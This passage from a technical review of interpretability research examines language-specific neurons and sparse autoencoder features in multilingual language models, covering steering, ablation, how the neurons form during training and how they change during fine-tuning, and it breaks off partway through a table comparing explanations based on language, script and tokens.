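When the prompt does not name the language, amplification brings most scores close to those the model gets when the prompt does name it. When the prompt already names the language, amplification adds little and often does harm, with scores falling in about two thirds of cases across all six models. Amplification thus helps the model use the right language but does not improve how well it writes that language. A model that can barely translate into Quechua still translates poorly when its Quechua neurons are amplified. The most notable exception is Swahili in Gemma 2 9B, where the score rose from 12.2 to 14.9 with the language named.

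Amplifying a language's own neurons slightly lowered perplexity in most languages, meaning the model predicted text a little better. Amplifying another language's neurons usually raised perplexity. The improvement doesn't require any new knowledge of grammar or vocabulary, since a constant signal for the right language could produce it.

The effect on task accuracy was even smaller. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the six models. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge, and XWinograd and XCOPA test common-sense reasoning.

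| Neurons amplified | INCLUDE | XWinograd | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the test language | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Those of another language | −0.3 | −5.5 | −3.3 |

Some languages gained up to 10 points, and a few low-resource ones, such as Quechua and Swahili, improved on XCOPA in some models. But with 18 languages, several tests and six models, some large gains are likely to occur by chance. The losses from amplifying another language's neurons are much more consistent, so amplifying a stronger language's neurons does not seem to transfer its abilities.

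Mondal and colleagues had also tried replacing activations at test time, in models already trained on the English version of each task. On XNLI, no replacement value raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points in any language. XQuAD was more sensitive. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, for LAPE neurons:

| Model and language | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
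|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama, Hindi | 64.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 49.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama, Chinese | 77.5 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 45.0 | 41.2 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 66.9 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 51.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 74.9 | 74.0 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 68.9 |

Setting the neurons to a mean value helped slightly in two cases and did serious harm in one. Mondal's group suggests that the neurons also carry information about the task, which a fixed value erases.

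They also conclude that setting neurons to zero raises perplexity without hurting task performance much. That holds for XNLI, but in this table setting them to zero lowers the score by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than setting them to the 10th percentile does. The neurons seem to matter when the model has to produce an answer in the language, but raising their activations above the normal level doesn't improve the answers.

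If fixed values erase useful information, scaling each activation might work better. Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, multiply the activations in a few late layers:

$$h' = h \otimes (1 - \lambda M_{\text{shared}} + \alpha M_{\text{spec}})$$

Here *h* holds the layer's activations. One mask marks neurons active in several languages, and the other marks neurons active in only one. The method slightly weakens the shared neurons by a factor λ, the ratio of language-specific to shared neurons. It strengthens or weakens the language-specific neurons by α, which the researchers set once per task. Since α can be negative, the gains don't necessarily come from amplification.

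Scaling raised average accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 0.3 to 5.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 to 1.8 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing activations with the mean, as Mondal's group did, lowered average accuracy in seven of the ten comparisons. On a test of choosing the right ending to a story, scaling raised Llama's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1% in Swahili and from 70.0% to 74.9% in Basque, but lowered it by 0.7 to 2.7 points in Burmese, Telugu and Arabic.

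The largest average gain, on XQuAD in Llama, is hard to interpret. It came mainly from Spanish, German and Romanian, which gained 12 to 16 points each. The unmodified model scored only 23.5 in English, far below what trained models achieve on this test, so it was probably giving answers in the wrong form. Scaling may have made the answers shorter or closer to the expected wording without improving comprehension. Pokharel and colleagues compared their method with the unmodified model and two other interventions, but not with scaling a random set of neurons. Their results make small task gains plausible, but do not show that language-specific neurons cause them.

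## How do the neurons form in pretraining and change when a model is adapted?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that language-specific neurons form during training because text in different languages uses largely separate tokens. Studies of partly trained models suggest that languages are most separate inside the model early in training and share more of it as training continues.

### Separate tokens, separate updates

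During pretraining, the model predicts each next token, and an optimiser then changes the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. How much a neuron changes depends on how strongly it responded. In the older form of the feed-forward block, the gradients for neuron *j* on one token are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = a_j\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \mathrm{act}'(x \cdot k_j)\,(v_j \cdot g)\,x$$

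Here *L* is the loss, *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, and act′ is the slope of the activation function. If the neuron does not fire and the slope is near zero, both gradients are near zero, so the token hardly changes the neuron.

Specialisation could then develop in four steps:

1. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, so different vectors enter the early layers.
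2. Some neurons happen to respond slightly more to the Chinese vectors.
3. Chinese text changes those neurons more than it changes others, and English text mostly leaves them alone.
4. Over billions of tokens the differences build up, until some neurons are useful mainly for Chinese.

Armstrong and colleagues do not explain where the initial preference comes from, but random starting weights would be enough to produce it. They also do not discuss very uneven training data. LLaMA-2's data had about 690 times as much English as Chinese, so a neuron that fires 100 times as often on Chinese as on English would still get about seven times as many updates from English. Yet LAPE finds thousands of Chinese neurons in the 70B version. Updates from Chinese text may be larger, because the model predicts it less well, but they would have to be much larger to compensate.

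### Languages compared with school subjects

If separate tokens produce specialised neurons, models should not have neurons specialised for academic subjects, because questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar. In August 2026, Armstrong and colleagues tested this on four subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They used the same three models as for languages and the same score, a neuron's share of average activity. They recorded activity on the questions without the answer choices because, in a pilot that included the choices, the activations had grouped by the letter the model was about to pick.

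None of the 939,008 neurons passed the 0.60 cut-off for a subject, while 0.65% to 1.14% passed it for a language or code. In each model, at least 99% of neurons had no subject share above 0.388. A neuron with no preference would have a share of 0.25 for each subject.

The models do represent the subject, since a linear classifier, or probe, identified it from the activations with more than 85% accuracy. A probe can combine many weak signals, so no single neuron has to be selective. Suppose the average activation of each of 1,000 neurons differs between two subjects by a tenth of a standard deviation, with independent noise. A probe using one neuron would identify the subject 52% of the time, while a probe using all 1,000 would reach 94%.

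This contrast fits the token account, but subjects and languages also differ in other ways. Every token of a Chinese text is Chinese, whereas only a few words in a biology question are about biology. A neuron might have an activation of 1.0 on biological terms and 0.05 on everything else. If those terms make up 5% of the tokens in biomedical questions and never occur elsewhere, the neuron averages 0.0975 on biomedical questions and 0.05 on each of the other three subjects. Biomedical questions then account for only 0.39 of the total across the four subjects, so the neuron would fail the test even though it detects biological terms perfectly. The four subject areas are also broad, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that narrower ones might reveal some structure.

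They did not measure how many tokens the categories share, although the account depends on it. If shared tokens limit specialisation, English and Spanish, which share many tokens, should have the most similar sets of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the most similar pair was Spanish and Chinese. This is only weak evidence against the account, because all the overlaps are tiny, partly due to how the score ranks neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* offers weak evidence for the account. Languages whose early-layer vectors lie close to those of English, such as Dutch and Italian, had fewer language-specific neurons in those layers, but similar grammar could also produce close vectors.

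Armstrong and colleagues examined only finished, instruction-tuned models and had to assume what their training data contained. A direct test would be to train a small model on English text in which half the documents use a duplicate copy of every token. Both halves would have the same grammar and topics, so only the tokens could explain why some neurons became more active on one half. Kallini and colleagues used a similar method to study transfer, giving Spanish its own copy of every token.

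### Models caught partway through training

Three studies have used released checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) to follow how languages separate or merge. None of them counts language-specific neurons in the feed-forward blocks at each checkpoint, so they give only indirect evidence of how those neurons form.

In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) asked whether BLOOM comes to use the same parts for grammar across languages. Their "neurons" are entries of the vector that passes between layers, not neurons in the sense used here. For each language and grammatical feature, such as singular versus plural, they trained a classifier to find the 50 most informative entries. They then measured the proportion of these entries that two languages shared.

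Overlap generally grew with training, but in the two smaller models it dropped to almost nothing at one checkpoint, step 600,000 for the 560-million-parameter model and step 400,000 for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. The 1.1-billion-parameter model later recovered. At those checkpoints the models had also become worse in English and performed close to chance in other languages. Wang, Minervini and Ponti suggest that small models may pass through bad configurations during training, but they say an error in saving the files could also be the cause.

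An error seems more likely. They had already discarded several duplicate checkpoints. The finished 560-million-parameter model has average overlaps of 7% for grammatical case and 15% for tense. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* later excluded two checkpoints of the same model because they appeared corrupted. The 1.7-billion-parameter version showed steady growth but had only four usable checkpoints.

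The drops also affect Wang, Minervini and Ponti's finding that checkpoints with more overlap were better at applying skills learned in English to other languages. For labelling parts of speech, the correlation between average overlap and average performance was 0.94 in the smallest model and 0.83 in the middle one. A single broken checkpoint, with almost no overlap and almost random answers, could produce much of that correlation. In the largest model, which had no such checkpoint, the correlation was 0.26 and not statistically significant. Correlations across individual language pairs were more consistent, at 0.53 to 0.72, but overlap and performance should both rise as a model learns, whether or not one causes the other.

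Riemenschneider and Frank studied two BLOOM models and a small model of their own. They first trained a probe to identify the language from a single token's vector. In BLOOM-560M at step 1,000, the probe worked well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell through the middle layers, and recovered towards the final layers. The weak language signal near the input may help explain why LAPE finds no language-specific neurons in the first four layers of BLOOM 7B.

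They then used translations of the same sentences to find neurons that respond to each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake". Early in training, the best neurons for a concept differed considerably between languages. By the end, two languages shared on average 83 of their top 500 neurons, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have different scripts, had very similar concept neurons. Separate tokens may therefore help to separate languages early in training, but they do not stop languages from sharing concept neurons later.

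A text-generation experiment by Riemenschneider and Frank supports the same conclusion. They fixed a concept's neurons at their median values on Spanish text about that concept, then had the model generate text from an empty prompt. At step 10,000, the output was mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it was still about the concept but mostly in English, so the neurons selected at the later step apparently encoded the concept but not the language. Neurons selected from Swahili text never made the model generate Swahili.

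Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, found a similar order in llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained on 950 billion tokens of English and 592 billion of Japanese. At each of six checkpoints, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few learned directions called features. For each of the 32,768 features, they collected up to 50 texts that most activated it, and called the feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text was in that language.

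At step 100, most features were mixed and responded to apparently random fragments. By step 10,000, more features were tied to one language. One responded to "known" in phrases like "also known as", and another to 設備, Japanese for "equipment". At the final checkpoint, the share of mixed features had risen again, and many of them now had a clear meaning in both languages, such as one that responded to passages that define a term.

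Inaba and colleagues trained a new autoencoder at each checkpoint, so they could not track individual features over time to see whether each one disappeared or merged with its counterpart in the other language. They also examined only layer 12 of 24. The last layers, where language-specific neurons are usually most common, may develop differently.

The order may also depend on the training data. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) suggests that balanced data could lead a model to form separate abstractions for each language at first, while a model that first learns one language thoroughly may form abstractions that extend to others. BLOOM and llm-jp were both trained on fairly mixed data. A model trained mostly on English, such as LLaMA-2, might never go through such a clear stage of separation.

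### Adding a language to a finished model

Researchers can compare a model's neurons before and after continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further on text in one language. In *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* (Basque for "Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"), Sarasua and Saralegi (2025) applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B and to Llama-eus-8B, a version trained further on Basque. They used a million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of Basque, Spanish, French and English.

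Basque had the most neurons in both models and English the fewest. After the extra training, the number of Basque neurons fell by about 17% and the numbers for the other three languages rose. The neurons' distribution across layers hardly changed, with a peak around layer 29 in both models. Sarasua and Saralegi conclude that a model has fewer language-specific neurons for the languages it knows better. Rahmanisa and colleagues saw a similar tendency in some models, which had few neurons for English and many for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil.

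The count is weaker evidence than it looks. LAPE selects about 1% of neurons in either model, so a drop in the Basque count almost guarantees a rise for other languages. Basque has no known relatives, while Spanish and French share many neurons, which could explain why Basque had the most neurons in both models. The study compares only the sizes of the sets, so it does not show how many of the original Basque neurons remained Basque neurons.

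In the original model, setting the Basque neurons to zero raised perplexity most in Basque. In the adapted model, Basque was no longer the most affected language. Similarly, removing the English neurons did not harm English most in either model. Sarasua and Saralegi suggest, as an unverified hypothesis, that a model spreads its knowledge of a main language over a very large number of neurons, so that the language-specific neurons lose their function.

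A simpler explanation is that the adapted model starts with lower perplexity in Basque, so the same proportional increase adds fewer points. Measuring the change in negative log-likelihood and comparing it with the change for a random control set of neurons would show whether the neurons really matter less.

Zhao and colleagues report a more extreme change in Chinese Llama, whose developers added Chinese tokens to the vocabulary, continued pretraining on Chinese and then tuned the model on Chinese instructions. They describe language-specific neurons as "notably absent" from the model but give no counts. Chinese tokens dominate its middle layers, but this does not establish that the neurons are gone. Their absence would be hard to reconcile with the token account, because adding tokens that only Chinese uses should have made Chinese more separate.

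CodeLlama 7B is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further, mainly on program code. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applied LAPE to this model for English and 11 programming languages, and found that only English had neurons whose removal clearly harmed it more than the other languages. As with Basque, heavy training did not leave any of the programming languages with neurons that only it needs. But programming languages share many keywords and symbols, so they may never have had separate neurons to lose.

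### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions, and often use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Le and Li tested whether neurons selected before this stage still matter after it. They took the sets that CRANE had selected in the base version of LLaMA-2 7B and removed them from the chat version. The table shows the change in the chat model's accuracy, in percentage points, on the same multiple-choice tests:

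| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −3.1 | −1.4 | −7.0 |
| Chinese | −0.8 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| Vietnamese | −2.9 | −2.2 | −12.0 |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons from the base model lowered performance by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English, so in the chat model these neurons keep most of their effect on Vietnamese and lose most of their effect on English. However, removing any of the three sets from the chat model, including the English one, harms Vietnamese most. Vietnamese may simply be the most fragile language, and the Vietnamese set may not have become more specific during tuning. Scores for open-ended answers support this, since removing the English neurons lowered the chat model's Vietnamese score by 3.8 points on a ten-point scale, while removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered it by 2.1. Le and Li reasonably conclude that some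 of the neurons keep their influence and others lose it, but the transfer test gives little evidence that the remaining influence is specific to a language.

Another comparison suggests that ordinary fine-tuning changes little. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, examining the parts that make verbs agree with their subjects. Tuning did not make these parts consistently more or less similar between languages.

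*PolyFact* (2026) applied LAPE to OLMo-2-7B before and after two kinds of training meant to make its factual answers consistent across languages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, barely changed the number of neurons per language or their distribution across layers. This is evidence against Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning explains why language neurons cluster near the output, although training on facts is narrower than general instruction tuning.

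Reinforcement learning had a larger effect. With GRPO, a method that rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same question, the selected neurons shifted strongly towards English. They also appeared later in the network, especially for languages in non-Latin scripts. *PolyFact* suggests that the reward may narrow the model's range of behaviour. Because LAPE selects a fixed share of neurons, the shift towards English could come from gains in English, losses in other languages or both.

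### Training answers to match English

Zhang, Lai and colleagues studied multilingual alignment, which here means making a model's answers in other languages agree with its English ones. They started from a version of Mistral 7B tuned for maths and sampled several answers to each question in nine languages. A translation model scored how probable each answer was as a translation of the English answer, and they trained the maths model to prefer the answers with higher scores. They then counted in how many of the ten languages each selected neuron fired often:

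| Languages in which the neuron fires often | Change in number of neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | −486 |
| 2 | −236 |
| 3 to 9 | +1,158 |
| All 10 | +971 |

They conclude that alignment encourages a model to use shared neurons instead of language-specific ones. The change varied by layer, with language-specific neurons becoming more common in the early layers and less common in the last one.

The loss was also fairly small, at about 9%. The reported averages imply about 5,560 language-specific neurons before training, and the sets before and after training overlapped by 95.6%. Measuring the same model on a different maths dataset changed the language-specific set more, with an overlap of 80.7%.

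Part of the shift may come from a general rise in firing rates rather than a change in preference. A neuron changes class whenever its firing rate in some language crosses a threshold. The changes in the table add up to about 16,000 more cases in which a neuron passes the threshold for a language. If the threshold stayed the same, a general rise in firing rates would move many neurons into the shared classes even if their relative preference for each language didn't change.

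The effect also appeared in languages outside the training data. When Zhang, Lai and colleagues aligned only Chinese and German with English, those two languages lost 37 language-specific neurons on average and gained 232 shared with some other languages. The remaining languages lost 36 and gained 205 on average. Maths accuracy also rose in most of the remaining languages, including Swahili, where it went from 50.4% to 59.2%. They suggest that the newly shared neurons cause these gains. Removing those neurons from the aligned model would test this, because accuracy in Swahili should then fall back towards 50.4% if they are right.

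## Do sparse autoencoder features capture language identity better than single neurons?

A neuron that responds to a language often also responds to unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these responses into features, and some of the features they find are active almost only on text in one language. Only a few experiments compare such features with language-specific neurons in the same model, and their results are mixed.

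### Superposition

A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. The directions overlap, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as any one text involves only a few of the concepts.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three things. French text raises both neurons to 0.7, dates raise only the first to 1, and program code raises only the second to 1. Neither neuron is specific to French, because one also fires on dates and the other on code. The combination (0.7, 0.7) still identifies French, but a method that scores neurons one at a time would miss it.

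### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to copy a model's activations through a much wider hidden layer in which few values are active. Given an activation vector *x*, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of *f* is zero or positive. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. In the basic version, training minimises the copying error plus a penalty on active features:

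$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *f*. JumpReLU autoencoders set an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

For the two neurons above, an autoencoder could learn three features:

$$f_{\mathrm{French}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.5(x_1 + x_2) - 2.5), \quad f_{\mathrm{dates}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f_{\mathrm{code}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

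The directions of the French, date and code features are (0.7, 0.7), (1, 0) and (0, 1). On French text the features take the values 1, 0 and 0, and the output is exactly (0.7, 0.7). On dates they take the values 0, 1 and 0. But a text with both dates and code gives the input (1, 1), which the autoencoder encodes as 2.5 units of French and reconstructs as (1.75, 1.75). Real autoencoders work with thousands of dimensions, where directions interfere less, but they make errors of this kind too.

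### Finding the features for a language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used autoencoders that other teams had trained on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 100 translated sentences in each of ten languages through the models and scored each feature *s* for each language *L*:

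$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \ne L} \mu_s^I$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activation on language *L*, and *K* is the number of languages. For most languages, one feature in each layer scored far higher than the rest.

The score subtracts a feature's average on the other languages from its average on the language in question, so a feature that two languages share can rank high. If a feature averages 10 on Spanish, 8 on French and 0 on the other eight languages, its French score is 8 − 10/9, or 6.9. A feature that averages 5 on French and 0 elsewhere scores only 5. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish.

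Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to autoencoder features as SAE-LAPE. They studied 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, using autoencoders trained on the outputs of its 16 feed-forward blocks. Each autoencoder has 131,072 features, for a total of about 2.1 million. LAPE's usual threshold for firing rates would exclude almost nothing, because most features are nearly always zero. Andrylie and colleagues instead required a feature to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in some language. It also had to fire less than half as often in every other language.

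Only 540 features passed, about 0.03% of the total. Most were in the middle and late layers, much like the LAPE neurons in the same model. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

The rule allows some features that are not very specific. One "English" feature in the last layer fires on 18% of English tokens and has an entropy of 1.90, about the same as that of a feature that fires equally often in six or seven languages. A Korean feature in layer 10 is much more selective, with an entropy of 0.16.

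That Korean feature also shows how automatic descriptions can mislead. A language model read the texts that activated the feature most strongly and described it as marking terms related to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Andrylie and colleagues cite it as a feature for historical and cultural concepts. But the feature was active in 1,994 Korean texts on all kinds of subjects, and when a second model used the description to predict which texts activate it, the model found only 4% of them. It is probably a feature for Korean that responds most strongly to that topic. Most descriptions predicted activation better, with a median accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

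In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) find features for a language without using text in any other language. They list the features active in every one of 100 sentences in the target language. Many of these respond to general properties of text, such as punctuation, so the method also runs sequences of random tokens through the model and discards every feature that is consistently active on those. In Llama 3.1 8B, usually fewer than five features per language remain at the layer they examined.

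Random tokens are a weak substitute for other languages. A feature that responds to any grammatical sentence would pass the filter, as would one shared by Spanish and Portuguese. Wong and colleagues also tested the top feature for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese on text in the other languages, and each barely activated. But English and German were the only closely related pair tested, so the results don't show whether closer pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese, share features.

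### Removing features

To test whether a model needs these features, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The intervention removes everything along that direction, including what other overlapping features contribute, so it is broader than setting one feature to zero.

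Removing the top two features for a language raised the loss on that language much more than on the others, though the amount varied greatly between layers. Wong and colleagues repeated the test with their own features in Llama 3.1 8B and also found selective damage, generally larger in the later layers. Neither team ran the same test with neurons, so these results do not show that features are more selective than neurons, although removing two directions out of thousands is a far smaller intervention than switching off hundreds of neurons.

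In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features together raised the French loss by more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Deng and colleagues describe the French features as synergistic, but they could also be backups for each other. If either feature is enough for the later layers to process the text as French, the loss would rise a lot only when both are removed.

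English is an exception, since removing its features from Llama 3.1 8B barely changed the loss on English text in most layers. Deng and colleagues left English out of their later tests because it behaves differently. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is mixed with general concepts and spread over many features. Another possible reason is that feature activations cannot be negative. Many of the neurons that best identify English in this model show little activity on English and are active on other languages. If the model marks English partly by the absence of other signals, there may be no English feature.

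### Steering with features

Deng and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to decide when to apply a steering vector, which they computed in the usual way as the difference between average activations in two languages. They added the vector only at tokens where the top two features of the source language were active, so it had little effect on text in other languages. They then tested whether the model, given text in one language, would continue in another. An ordinary steering vector at one layer succeeded 85.7% of the time, averaged over nine languages and three models. Feature-gated vectors at three layers succeeded 88.8% of the time and did less harm to other languages in 25 of 27 cases.

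In this study, the features only control whether the steering vector is applied. A few language-specific neurons might also be able to do this, but the study did not test them.

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed the output language by raising a single feature at a single layer. They looked for features in Gemma 2 whose activations differ most between English sentences and their translations, and raised one by its average difference while the model continued an English prompt. The table compares the best results for Gemma 2 9B with those from its instruction-tuned version when the prompt named the language:

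| Target language | One feature raised | Language named in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% |

Chou and colleagues also measured how similar each output's meaning was to the prompt's, scoring outputs in the wrong language as zero. Dividing their average scores by the success rates gives the average similarity for outputs in the right language, which is 0.46 to 0.52 with steering and 0.74 to 0.78 with prompting. Steering produces the right language more often, but its outputs are less similar in meaning to the prompt. Part of the gap in similarity could come from the instruction-tuned model restating the question in its answer.

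Wong and colleagues built steering vectors from their selected features and compared them with several other methods. The models had to translate English sentences into twelve languages. The prompt did not name the language, except in the prompting baseline. Each score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by their BLEU score:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
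|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features (LangFIR) | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffMean with Deng's gate | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| Difference of average feature activations | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Language named in prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

LangFIR outperforms DiffMean by only 1.3 points on average, but unlike DiffMean, it doesn't need text in other languages. LangFIR worked about as well in Llama with only ten sentences per language. That could make it useful for languages with little text, though the study mostly covered languages with a moderate or large amount.

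The gate did much worse than plain DiffMean in both Gemma models. The source language in this task is English, so the gate has to rely on English features. These are weak or missing, which may explain the poor results.

Naming the language in the prompt worked better than any of these methods for translation. It did worse than all of them when the models had to answer in another language questions about a long English passage, because the models nearly always answered in English. LangFIR had the highest average on this task too, 19.4 compared with 18.9 for DiffMean.

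### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the language model, but sparse autoencoder features come from a second network and depend on the text used to train it. The autoencoders that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, Spanish, French and Italian. Those for Gemma 2 were also trained mainly on English.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the languages in the training text have the fewest features. SAE-LAPE found 5 features for Spanish and 13 for German, but 26 for Russian and 37 for Vietnamese. An autoencoder trained on a lot of Spanish may learn narrow features, such as one for a particular verb ending, that fire in too few texts to pass the 98% rule. One trained on almost no Vietnamese may respond to all of it with the same few features. Several of the "Vietnamese" features promote unrelated tokens such as "Romania" or "Cleveland",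 which fits this explanation. The number of features found for a language therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

Copying errors matter too, and the translation results give a way to see them. Because the decoder is linear, converting a difference between average feature activations back into the residual stream gives

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}(\bar{f}_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar{f}_{\mathrm{source}}) = \bar{\hat{x}}_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar{\hat{x}}_{\mathrm{source}}$$

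If the autoencoder reconstructed its input perfectly, this would be the DiffMean vector. The two methods score almost the same in the Gemma models. In Llama, the autoencoder method scores 4.7 and DiffMean scores 22.2, so the autoencoder probably distorts the difference between languages there, although the choice of layer and strength could also contribute. LangFIR avoids the problem by selecting a few features from the same autoencoder, and it scores 23.4.

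In a 2026 study of antonyms in nine languages, Arora and colleagues found that the circuits of neurons behind a model's answers can be sparse. This weakens the argument that superposition makes autoencoders necessary for a compact explanation. It does not show that individual neurons stand for single concepts, and a small circuit can still contain neurons with several roles.

### Direct comparisons

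Andrylie and colleagues compared features and neurons as language identifiers. For each text, they counted how often each language's features fired and chose the language with the highest count. They did the same with LAPE neurons and compared both with fastText. In Llama 3.2 1B, features came close to fastText and neurons did poorly. The accuracies for the Gemma models were closer together:

| Model | Features | Neurons | fastText |
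|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% |

Both methods nearly always failed to identify English texts. In Gemma 2 9B, the features identified none of them and the neurons identified 10%. Raw counts favour languages with many selected features, and English had the fewest.

The features also had to meet a stricter selection rule than the neurons. A feature had to fire in nearly every text and be selective for a single language, while LAPE can assign a neuron to several languages. This difference may explain part of the features' advantage in Llama, and applying the stricter rule to neurons would show how much.

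In a second comparison, Andrylie and colleagues suppressed each language's features or neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and measured perplexity. At every token, they subtracted each unit's output direction, scaled by a tenth of the unit's highest activation. The table shows their results for six languages, converted from perplexity to increases in negative log-likelihood, in nats. "Others" is the average over the other 14 languages.

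| Language suppressed | Features, same language | Features, others | Neurons, same language | Neurons, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Hindi | 1.13 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Italian | 1.43 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese | 2.90 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

For German, features and neurons are about equally selective. For the other languages, suppressing features damages the target language more than suppressing neurons does, both in total and relative to the damage to other languages. Andrylie and colleagues conclude that features are less mixed than neurons.

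However, the comparison is not quite fair to neurons. The total size of the change differed between features and neurons because the two sets differ in number and highest activation. Llama's feed-forward blocks are also gated, so the number that scales a neuron's output vector is negative about half the time. Andrylie and colleagues scaled the change by the gate value alone and always subtracted it, which may have strengthened the neuron's effect on many tokens instead of suppressing it. That could explain why suppressing the Hindi neurons did three times as much damage to other languages as to Hindi.

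Stronger suppression of features was not selective either. At twice the strength, suppressing the Japanese features lowered accuracy on English common-sense questions from 81% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Suppressing the French features had almost no effect on any language, including French. Suppressing features only in the middle layers hardly changed accuracy.

Neurons did much better than autoencoder features in the one direct comparison of steering. In *CLaS-Bench*'s tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons scored higher in all 32 languages, averaging 80.1 versus 42.3 for the autoencoder method. But that method adds the whole difference between average feature activations, an approach that also failed when Wong and colleagues tried it in the base version of Llama. The autoencoder method in *CLaS-Bench* was also limited to layers that had trained autoencoders.

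A better test would compare neurons with a few selected features. *CLaS-Bench* and LangFIR both included DiffMean, which allows an indirect comparison. In *CLaS-Bench*, neurons scored 4.4 points below DiffMean, while LangFIR's features scored 1.2 points above it in the base version of the same model. This suggests that well-chosen features could steer at least as well as neurons, but the two studies used different tasks and scores. Running LangFIR's features on *CLaS-Bench* would answer the question for this model.

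## Do the neurons respond to the language itself or to its script and tokens?

Tests that separate the effects of language, script and tokens suggest that most of the neurons LAPE selects depend heavily on how the text is written. Script cannot explain all of them, because LAPE also finds different neurons for French and Spanish, which share an alphabet. Those neurons must respond to differences in either the tokens or the languages themselves.

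### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have changed the script of a text, scrambled its words, and put a foreign noun at the end of a sentence. The explanations predict different results:

| Change to the text | Neuron responds to the language | Neuron responds to the script | Neuron responds to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari | Still fires | Stops firing | Stops firing |
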